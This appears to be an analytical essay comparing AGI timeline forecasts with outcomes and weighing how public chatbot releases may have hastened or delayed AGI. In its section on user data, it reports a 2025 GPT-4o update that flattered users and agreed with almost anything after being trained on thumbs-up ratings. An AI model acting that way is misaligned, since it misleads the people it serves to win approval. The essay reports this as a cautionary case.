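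Hassabis's estimates of the time left until AGI have become shorter. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide. The Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he thought it very likely within five years, and that in June he said three to five years, give or take a year at most. In October he said two to three years.

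In calendar years, Hassabis's December estimate ran from late 2030 to late 2035, and his October estimate runs from late 2028 to late 2029. The start of the range moved two years earlier and the end moved six years earlier, so he has mainly become more certain that AGI won't take long. That is a large shift for ten months, especially as he still listed continual learning, memory and consistency as unsolved problems in April.

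Demis Hassabis's estimates haven't always moved in the same direction. In May 2023 he said AGI could be "just a few years" away, as Bove reported in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* (2023). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, quotes an interview in which he said AI systems were still far from being able to invent a game like Go or come up with relativity, and then said AGI was probably three to five years away. The post describes this combination as remarkable.

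Google funds Hassabis's laboratory, but he also runs Isomorphic Labs, an AI-based drug company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). In August he stopped managing DeepMind day to day to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He has also admitted using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. His predicted dates may still be sincere, but he has reasons other than accuracy for stating them forcefully.

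Amodei's prediction has the earliest deadline in the table. The Free Press Journal (2026) traces it to remarks at Davos in January 2025, so his two to three years end between January 2027 and January 2028.

Forecasts by OpenAI's leaders are harder to check. On 1 December 2026 Altman told a conference that progress would speed up again in 2027, and that by the end of that year what people expect AI to do would have "totally changed", according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). It's hard to imagine a result that would clearly prove him wrong. The day before, he and Brockman had proposed limits on how far superintelligence should be allowed to exceed people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it. If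 companies adopted such limits, some of these forecasts could fail because of that decision, not because the technology was harder to build than expected.

Brockman said in September that people looking back would probably date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler recounts. OpenAI's launch materials did not make the claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Brockman later wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). That claim can't easily be disproved because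 it doesn't commit to a particular model.

By contrast, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage published a list of ten criteria for AGI, and Marcus estimates that Astra meets one or two. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) notes that the list is a proposal, not an accepted standard. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus calls projections that AGI is imminent "widely off the mark". Neither he nor LeCun gives a date, so their predictions are also hard to score. If AGI arrived in 2029 from a system that combined a language model with other parts, LeCun could say that language models alone hadn't been enough.

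Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, expects superintelligence sooner than Hassabis expects AGI. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, he calls AI's abilities "spiky" and says AI is already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but can still lack common sense. He thinks strategy, persuasion and cybersecurity matter more than performance on individual tasks. A system could be superhuman at those three and still not meet the usual definitions of AGI, which may explain why his date is so early.

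### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Almost 2,000 people have answered Metaculus's question about when AGI will arrive. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the median forecast in 2020 put AGI 50 years away. By February 2026, the forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

However, both dates had moved about two years later over the previous year, even though AI did better than many forecasters expected on mathematics and programming tests in that period. This may be because Metaculus's definition includes general robotic ability, and robotics has improved more slowly than software. 80,000 Hours says the definition is too easy to meet in other respects because it doesn't require long periods of independent work or new scientific ideas. A system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote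 jobs.

### Turning a trend into a date

The AI Futures Project became well known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI learns to do all of its developers' coding during 2027. It then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows later that year. In December 2025 the group moved its forecast for automated coding into the 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave his own estimate as "around 2030".

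The change was smaller than it looks, because 2027 was the group's mode, or single most likely year, not its median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of automated coding in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and less in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total passes 50%. Kokotajlo said his group had expected it to take longer than 2027 even when the scenario came out.

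The AI Futures Project runs a yearly survey on the developments it considers most important to track. They include benchmark scores, revenue and "uplift", meaning how much faster AI makes people's work. A simplified calculation shows how these can lead to a date. It starts with METR's time horizon:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

METR measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026. To reach 2,000 hours, about a year of human work, the horizon would have to double seven times (16 × 2⁷ = 2,048). If each doubling takes four months, this would take 28 months, until September 2028.

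Uplift affects the doubling time because if AI speeds up AI research, each doubling should take less time than the last. But research speeds up less than coding does. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours would now take 55, with five for coding and 50 for everything else, so the researcher would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Faster coding also doesn't remove the need for computing power to run experiments.

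Revenue affects AI progress mainly through the computing power it buys. Companies have to pay for larger training runs, and if their revenue stops growing, they will eventually have to buy fewer chips, so doublings would take longer.

The table shows when the horizon would reach three targets, starting from 16 hours in May 2026 and taking about four months to double the first time.

| Target horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | Every doubling four months | Each doubling 10% longer than the last |
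|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | May 2027 | Mid-2027 | August 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | Early 2028 | September 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 | Late 2031 |

Whether progress speeds up or slows down hardly affects the predicted date for a horizon of one month of work, but it changes the date for ten years of work by more than three years. The choice of target can matter even more. If each doubling of the horizon takes longer than the last, raising the target from one month to ten years moves the date by more than four years. No experiment shows how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace a programmer.

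METR's tasks are mostly in software, so even the last row isn't a date for AGI. Going from automated coding to AGI or superintelligence requires further assumptions about how much improvements in coding help with everything else. Nobody has been able to measure that step, which takes several years in the AI Futures Project's December forecast and only months in *AI 2027*.

The group has since compared the scenario with events and found that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The scenario covers about 32 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 70% to 90% of that speed, the same events would take 36 to 46 months and end between March 2028 and early 2029. This is far earlier than 2034, but most of the scenario's acceleration comes near the end, so progress close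 to its pace in the first half is weak evidence about the second half.

### Predictions that were too early

Predictions of human-level machines are almost as old as AI research, and two of the early ones have not come true. In 1965 the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car.

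This record may make AGI forecasters look worse than they are. Until AGI exists, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. A prediction of AGI in 2090 may be 60 years too late, but nobody can know that yet. The many failed forecasts show that people have often been overconfident, but not that today's forecasts are more likely to be too early than too late.

More specific predictions are easier to learn from. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that within five years AI would read scans better than radiologists and replace them. Ten years later, hospitals still employ many radiologists, and forecasters expect the number to grow. In Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton gives two reasons for his mistake.

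One explanation for Hinton's wrong forecast about radiologists is that he misjudged demand. When AI helps radiologists read scans faster, scans become cheaper and doctors order more of them. If each scan takes a radiologist half as long but hospitals do twice as many, they need the same number of radiologists. The other explanation is that Hinton based his idea of the job on one former student, a radiologist who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. Many radiologists do much more than that.

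Hinton was more accurate about the technology than about the occupation. He says regulators have now approved about 100 AI systems for interpreting scans. He predicted that AI would take over this task and assumed that the occupation would disappear as a result. AI Impacts' respondents may have been trying to avoid the same mistake when they gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three other failed forecasts, all due in 2025. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human. By August 2026 the site had graded five of the 12 forecasts it lists and counted only one as correct, a prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical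 Olympiad by 2025.

The score of one out of five may not be typical of forecasts in general, because the site collects what it calls the loudest public predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Some grades also depend on interpretation. A company that used an agent for customer service in 2025 might say that the agent had joined the workforce. If Anthropic's count is right that Claude was writing more than 90% of its new code in November 2026, Amodei's prediction came true at his own company about a year late. That count is weak evidence about code written elsewhere.

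### Predictions that were too late

AI researchers have underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027. In 2023 they moved that estimate to 2025, but 80,000 Hours thinks AI could arguably do this already in 2023 and certainly could by 2024.

Their predictions about mathematics were much further off. Todd reports that the median respondent in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each, in about 2054. The same survey put the 50% date for HLMI at 2042, so respondents apparently expected machines to beat human workers at every task before solving such a problem. The two predictions are consistent because almost no human worker could solve one either.

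In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If the proof is correct, the researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late. But no independent group has fully verified it, and Todd says formal validation could take several years.

OpenAI claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems in October. The Next Web reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without such proofs could contain errors. Even with Lean, mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement the computer checked matches the intended problem, and decide whether the problem was important. FrontierMath results are easier to verify because its problems have known answers,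 so a score doesn't depend on anyone accepting a new proof.

The 2054 forecast would probably be much too late even if the Navier–Stokes proof failed, because a confirmed solution to another long-standing problem could also count. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this kind of progress, and Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" in July 2025. Marcus looks wrong about mathematics so far, but he could still be right about AGI, since a system can be very good at proofs and still fail most of his ten criteria.

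#### Benchmarks and revenue

Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared the panel's forecasts and others with results up to October 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did the same for an earlier survey. The table shows their main findings. OSWorld tests computer use, Cybench tests cybersecurity skills, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains difficult programming problems.

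| Target | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Median in Epoch AI's analysis | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Median in Epoch AI's analysis | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Median in Epoch AI's analysis | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
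| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | Most of the LEAP panel | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Run rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist was even further off. Even *AI 2027*, which describes unusually fast progress, put the largest company's revenue at little more than half the actual figure.

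Todd thinks he underestimated benchmark scores partly because he misread the shape of the curve. If a score doubles every few months, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Two doublings take a score of 2% to only 8%, which looks slow, but two more take it to 32%. He also wasn't sure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

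#### The persuasion tournament

An older set of forecasts shows the same error. Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and good arguments about long-term dangers. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall.

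Language models did much better than either superforecasters or experts had expected on three tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting elections, wars and similar events. Assuming that things will mostly stay the same is often a good strategy for such events, but it works badly for something that is improving very quickly.

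Superforecasters seem to expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022. That year, the 33 who answered a question about AGI gave a 25% chance of it arriving by about 2048. In LEAP's figures from spring 2026, superforecasters gave about a 40% chance by 2047, though the definition of AGI was different.

#### A model that may have been 20 years late

The most influential AGI forecast of the early 2020s came from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In 2020 she estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then estimated how quickly the available computation was growing, counting better algorithms as extra computation. The date follows from a division:

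years remaining = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Small changes in the growth factor greatly change the estimated time to AGI. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as today's best model. Reaching that amount takes 25 years if the supply triples every year, and 12 if it grows tenfold.

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and the importance of computing power, but says her date was about 20 years too late. In 2023, Tom Davidson updated the forecast to allow for AI that improves itself, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

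AGI hasn't arrived by most definitions, so the verdict that Cotra's forecast was "20 years too late" is based on what people in the field now expect. If current forecasts turn out to be too early, hers could still be more accurate.

### Which forecasters have done best

Todd concludes that over the 18 months to October 2026 almost everyone expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. His rule is that what leaders said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

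The rule multiplies the forecast time by one to three. Applied to Hassabis's two to three years, it would put AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. This is only an illustration, because a rule based on short-term predictions may not work for long-term ones, and the difficult parts of AGI may be the ones no company has worked out how to build.

Another reason for caution is that Todd is scoring himself among others, and he argued in a well-known March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He admits some bad misses, including giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. But he counts three of his five formal forecasts as within his expected range, and at least two of those don't come due until the end of 2026. 80,000 Hours also rates company leaders as the group that has been most right recently, but it published Todd's 2025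 article, so its judgement isn't fully independent of his.

"Almost everyone" is also an overstatement. In the survey Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was nearly exact, and it was higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, though it later revised the actual result up by six points, which increased the error. In its summary of 2025, the AI Futures Project said forecasters were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on public attention to AI.

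The many forecasts that were too low are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. If a forecaster underestimates how fast one trend is moving, their forecasts for mathematics, programming and time horizons will all be too low. These errors share a cause, so they aren't three separate reasons to expect AGI sooner.

Someone who forecasts benchmarks well may still be wrong about AGI. Suppose two people each predicted a FrontierMath score of 94% for September 2026. One thinks AGI is mostly a matter of better reasoning and expects it in 2028. The other thinks it also requires learning on the job, which FrontierMath doesn't measure, and expects it in 2045. They would get the same score for accuracy. To test whose view of AGI is better, forecasters would have to make predictions on which the two disagree, such as how much an agent will improve over six months in the same job.

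### Growth and employment

Forecasters who expected AI to have small effects on the economy have done well. Like most of them, Todd expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says it hasn't.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the one that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, which makes it more puzzling that growth and job losses haven't followed. So having been right about AI's abilities isn't enough reason to trust someone's predictions about its effects.

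AI's effect on the economy may be hard to see partly because AI still plays a small part in most work. Most forecasters expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. If those tasks took up 5.7% of working time and AI made them a fifth shorter, it would save about 1.1% of all working hours (0.057 × 0.2). Spread over several years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in economic growth.

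## How releasing chatbots to the public could bring AGI closer

Most forecasts of AGI moved earlier after ChatGPT came out. This shortened the estimated distance to AGI, meaning how far away people believe it is, but surprising people doesn't shorten the actual distance, which is the work and time that remain.

OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model that had finished training in early 2022. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the public saw progress the company had already made, so the release did not immediately bring the technology closer to AGI.

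A release can still shorten the actual distance if it leads people to do work they wouldn't otherwise have done:

time remaining = work remaining ÷ work done per year

Suppose AGI needs another 100 units of work and researchers do five units a year, so it is 20 years away. If a popular chatbot attracts enough money and people to raise the pace to 6.25 units a year, the time falls to 16 years. The public's estimate of the remaining time might fall from 60 years to ten, but this affects the actual time only if people act on it, for example by investing. Sarma and colleagues write that influential forecasting models increasingly shape both expectations and investment in AI, so a belief that AGI is near could help to bring it nearer, even if the belief was initially wrong.

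How much difference a release made depends on what would have happened otherwise. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, another company would probably have released something similar before long. Google already had LaMDA, and Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. If a rival's chatbot had set off the same boom a year later, ChatGPT brought AGI forward by a year at most. The effect of public chatbots in general has to be judged against a world that is harder to imagine, in which no company ever let the public use one but companies could still build language models and sell them to businesses.

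### Money

Developers need computing power, or "compute", to train models, test ideas and answer users, and they pay for it with revenue and investors' money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) credits ChatGPT with starting the AI boom. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI compute equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Epoch AI uses as a unit. OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, or roughly fourfold a year.

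How companies use this compute matters, because answering a question about a recipe doesn't bring AGI closer. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI with figures from Anthropic's prospectus, as analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
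| Revenue | About $3.7 billion | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute for serving users | About $1.8 billion | At most $1.1 billion | At most $3.0 billion |
| Compute for research, training and internal use | About $5 billion | At least $1.2 billion | At least $5.9 billion |

The split is partly guesswork because Anthropic doesn't publish what free users cost, so Tom's Hardware estimated it. The OpenAI figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so those for the last months of the year are projections. The figures also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

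OpenAI spent more on research and training than on serving users, and so did Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost more than its revenue, so investors must have paid for some of it. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2025, when it spent $7.3 billion on compute and had $4.6 billion in revenue, according to figures that thezvi quotes. But in the first half of 2026, its revenue was almost twice its total spending on compute. Popular products seem to have funded research first by attracting investors and only later through sales.

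Extra money also pays for research beyond building larger models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs of released models used 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The shares at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. If LeCun and Hassabis are right that current systems lack something important, a company would probably find it through this exploratory work.

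#### What faster growth would save

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. As an illustration, suppose AGI needs 100 times as much training compute as today's largest run, and nothing else:

years needed = log(100) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

At fivefold growth this takes about 2.9 years, and at threefold growth about 4.2 years. If income from chatbots accounts for the difference between the two rates, it brings AGI forward by about 1.3 years. The table shows the results for other assumptions.

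| Increase needed | Fivefold growth | Threefold growth | Twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 4.2 years | 6.6 years |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 8.4 years | 13.3 years |

Faster funding brings AGI forward by only a few months if AGI is already close, but by many years if AGI is far off and compute would otherwise have grown slowly. Nobody knows which case is right, or whether any amount of compute would be enough without new ideas.

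The savings also depend on fast growth continuing. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their supply every year while the world total triples. Within five years they would be using about 80% of the world's AI compute. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world total. For it to keep quadrupling, companies would have to more than double their spending on AI chips and data centres each year, and that spending is already near $1 trillion.

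If spending grows fivefold a year for two years and then twofold a year, it rises 25 times in the first two years and reaches the hundredfold increase after two more. That is only about two months faster than steady threefold growth. A boom leads companies to buy earlier, but a later slowdown can cancel most of the time saved.

#### Whether money is the limit

Companies may already have more money than they can turn into compute. In June 2026 Anthropic still held more than 90% of the capital it had raised, and it told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had. One study in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a good month of sales does little for research that month. Money matters more over several years, because large orders persuade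 suppliers to build chip factories and power stations.

Training compute was also growing quickly before the public had chatbots. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. For leading language models, it estimates growth of about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. These averages show no obvious jump after ChatGPT's release, although there could have been one that they don't reveal.

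ChatGPT may have helped keep this trend going. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so using five times as much compute each year costs about 3.8 times as much. At that rate, a $10 million training run would be followed five years later by one costing about $8.5 billion. A research department might cover $10 million from its budget, but $8.5 billion would have to come from customers or very optimistic investors. Chip sales give some support to this account. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips surged in 2023 and has since grown about 2.5-fold a year.

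Businesses might have supplied the money without any public chatbot. In June 2022, Microsoft's GitHub began charging programmers for Copilot, a tool that suggests code using an OpenAI model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses using Claude for software and office work, and that nearly 12,000 organisations each pay the company at least $100,000 a year. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at only threefold, although far more people use its chatbot. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

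A company doesn't need a mass audience to pay for a lot of compute. But many of Anthropic's business customers probably tried ChatGPT before they thought of buying a language model for work, and Anthropic's investors had seen what ChatGPT did for OpenAI. Without public chatbots, the money would probably still have come, but later and perhaps more slowly.

### Data from users

Developers learn from public conversations what people ask for, including vague and badly spelled requests that a professional writing test questions might not think of. Users also rate answers, rephrase questions that the chatbot misunderstood, and keep or delete the code it writes. Developers can train the next model on all of this.

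The best-known study of this kind of training, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), came out before ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected requests, mostly from customers trying out earlier models. They paid about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, then trained versions of GPT-3 on the results, with rankings for only about 33,000 requests. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

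If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users rated a single answer, OpenAI would get 1.2 million ratings a week. But Ouyang and colleagues got a large improvement from a tiny fraction of that, which suggests that the number of ratings stopped being the main difficulty long ago.

Training a model on public ratings can also teach it the wrong behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. People like agreement, so a model that learns from their ratings may become more pleasant and less accurate. Users also can't reliably rate work they can't check, such as a long proof, and a system close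 to AGI would produce a lot of such work.

For abilities such as mathematics and programming, problems whose answers a computer can check are a better source of training data than users' conversations. DeepSeek used such problems to train R1-Zero, an experimental model it described in January 2025, without giving it worked solutions by people. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. Developers also have models write artificial ("synthetic") training data, which Denain and Wu list as one use of research compute, and neither method requires conversations with the public.

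Company policies provide a rough test of how much user data matters. OpenAI trains on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it doesn't train on those of business customers. Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer conversations by default, though it could use those that users had rated or its safety systems had flagged. It then began asking consumers for permission, with the setting on by default. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading programming models of its time, under the old policy, so a company could build a leading model with little of this data. Still, the change of policy suggests that Anthropic thought the data was useful.

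Without a public chatbot, developers would have had fewer requests to learn from, but they could have collected some from paid contractors and business customers, as OpenAI did before 2022. User data seems to have done more to make chatbots pleasant and useful than to bring AGI closer.

That could change if the missing ability is learning on the job. Records of long projects with real users show how an assistant should adapt to one person's corrections over six months, which a mathematics problem or a single rating cannot show. Paying contractors to produce similar records would be expensive. No published study has yet shown that training on such records produces a model that keeps learning after release.

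### Rivalry

Google had language models before ChatGPT but was careful about who could use them. ChatGPT reportedly caused a "code red" at Google because it threatened the company's search business. Fortune (2023) reported on 1 February that Google had told one of its AI teams to prioritise a response to ChatGPT, citing an internal memo that CNBC had seen. Five days later Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA (Fortune, 2023).

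After ChatGPT's launch, Google wanted to add generative AI within months to every major service with more than a billion users, according to The Decoder, which cited Bloomberg's sources. In April 2023 it also merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said of ChatGPT's launch that he "knew the window had shifted", according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reports that Altman raised the same kind of alarm at OpenAI three years after ChatGPT had alarmed Google.

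Rivalry could speed up progress towards AGI if companies that fear falling behind spend more on research and try more approaches. New competitors can have the same effect. Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China all started in 2023.

Open-weight models add to the pressure, since users don't have to pay the developer. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI argued that a company with such a small lead can't keep its advantage for long by selling the same model, and has to build better models or compete on something else, such as how well its product works with other software.

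Public access makes it easier for other companies to catch up with the leaders. Anyone with an account can question a leading model and train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way. They expected companies that can copy the leaders to spend less on experiments and a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax's figures fit this prediction, but Z.ai's don't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

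Copying helps companies catch up, however, and AGI comes sooner only if someone improves on the best existing models. Distillation can lead to this indirectly, by forcing the leader to work faster or by giving more teams a good model to experiment on. But competition can also speed up a product's release without bringing AGI closer. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably chose not to train GPT-5 on a larger scale because that would have taken longer and it was under market pressure to release something. Much of Google's response in 2023 was to add AI features to existing services, which isn't obviously research towards AGI.

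Laboratories were already rivals before 2022. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model about three times the size of GPT-3, and in May Meta let researchers download OPT, a model the size of GPT-3. Z.ai and MiniMax both existed before ChatGPT. Without public chatbots, these companies would presumably have kept competing over research results and business customers.

They would have had less reason to hurry, though. A chatbot that answered questions people would otherwise search on Google threatened the company's search income in a way that a better research paper from OpenAI didn't. Google provides the clearest evidence for any of these effects, because it had the technology, held it back, and changed course within about two months of ChatGPT's launch. The record doesn't show how much of the extra effort went into research that Google would otherwise have done later or not at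 all.

### People and attention

ChatGPT also made AI more attractive to students, entrepreneurs and politicians. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, rose from about 10,400 in 2022 to about 21,600 in 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* counted 99 newly funded generative AI companies in 2023, up from 56 in 2022. Investment in generative AI companies grew roughly eightfold to $25.2 billion, even though total private investment in AI fell.

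Submissions to the NeurIPS conference had already tripled from about 3,200 in 2017 to 9,500 in 2020, when hardly anyone outside the field had talked to a language model. They then rose only slightly until 2022. ChatGPT may have restarted the growth, but language models also make papers quicker to write, so a doubling of submissions doesn't mean that the number of researchers or good ideas has doubled.

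More people working in AI will bring AGI closer only if they work on the problems that stand in its way. Most start-ups that use language models build products for particular customers, such as software that summarises medical notes. If half of the people now in AI worked on general abilities, and the field doubled in size but only one newcomer in ten did the same, the number working on general abilities would rise by 20%. Progress would probably speed up by less than that, because newcomers need years of training and may not get enough compute to test their ideas on large models.

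Governments also paid more attention to AI after 2022. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, which became the AI Security Institute. In March 2024 India approved about $1.25 billion for a national programme that includes computing power for researchers and start-ups. Spending like India's could help more people do research. The British institute works mostly on safety and security, which may or may not affect how soon AGI arrives. Some government action on AI came before ChatGPT. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, almost two months before the chatbot's launch.

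A public release also lets scientists use the models in their own work. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints whose authors acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Most of these mathematicians would have had no access if the laboratories had kept their models private. But the use that matters most for AGI is AI research itself, which doesn't depend on a public release in the same way. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month, and they could have used those agents even if OpenAI had never released them.

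Attention is the hardest of these influences to separate from the others. Many of the new researchers and start-ups needed the investment that followed ChatGPT, and some of that investment came from companies afraid of losing to OpenAI. If the investment brought AGI a year closer and the extra researchers seemed to bring it another year closer, the combined effect could still be close to one year, because much of the money was spent on hiring those researchers.

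## How releasing chatbots could delay AGI, and what the net effect may be

The boom that followed ChatGPT could also have delayed AGI, either by drawing people and money into work that doesn't lead to it or by causing a backlash against AI.

### Did language models crowd out better ideas?

In June 2024 François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said it had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and had set off excitement about language models that drew people and money away from everything else. He called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. Yann LeCun had also called them an off-ramp in February 2023, and he has advised students who want to build the next generation of AI not to work on them.

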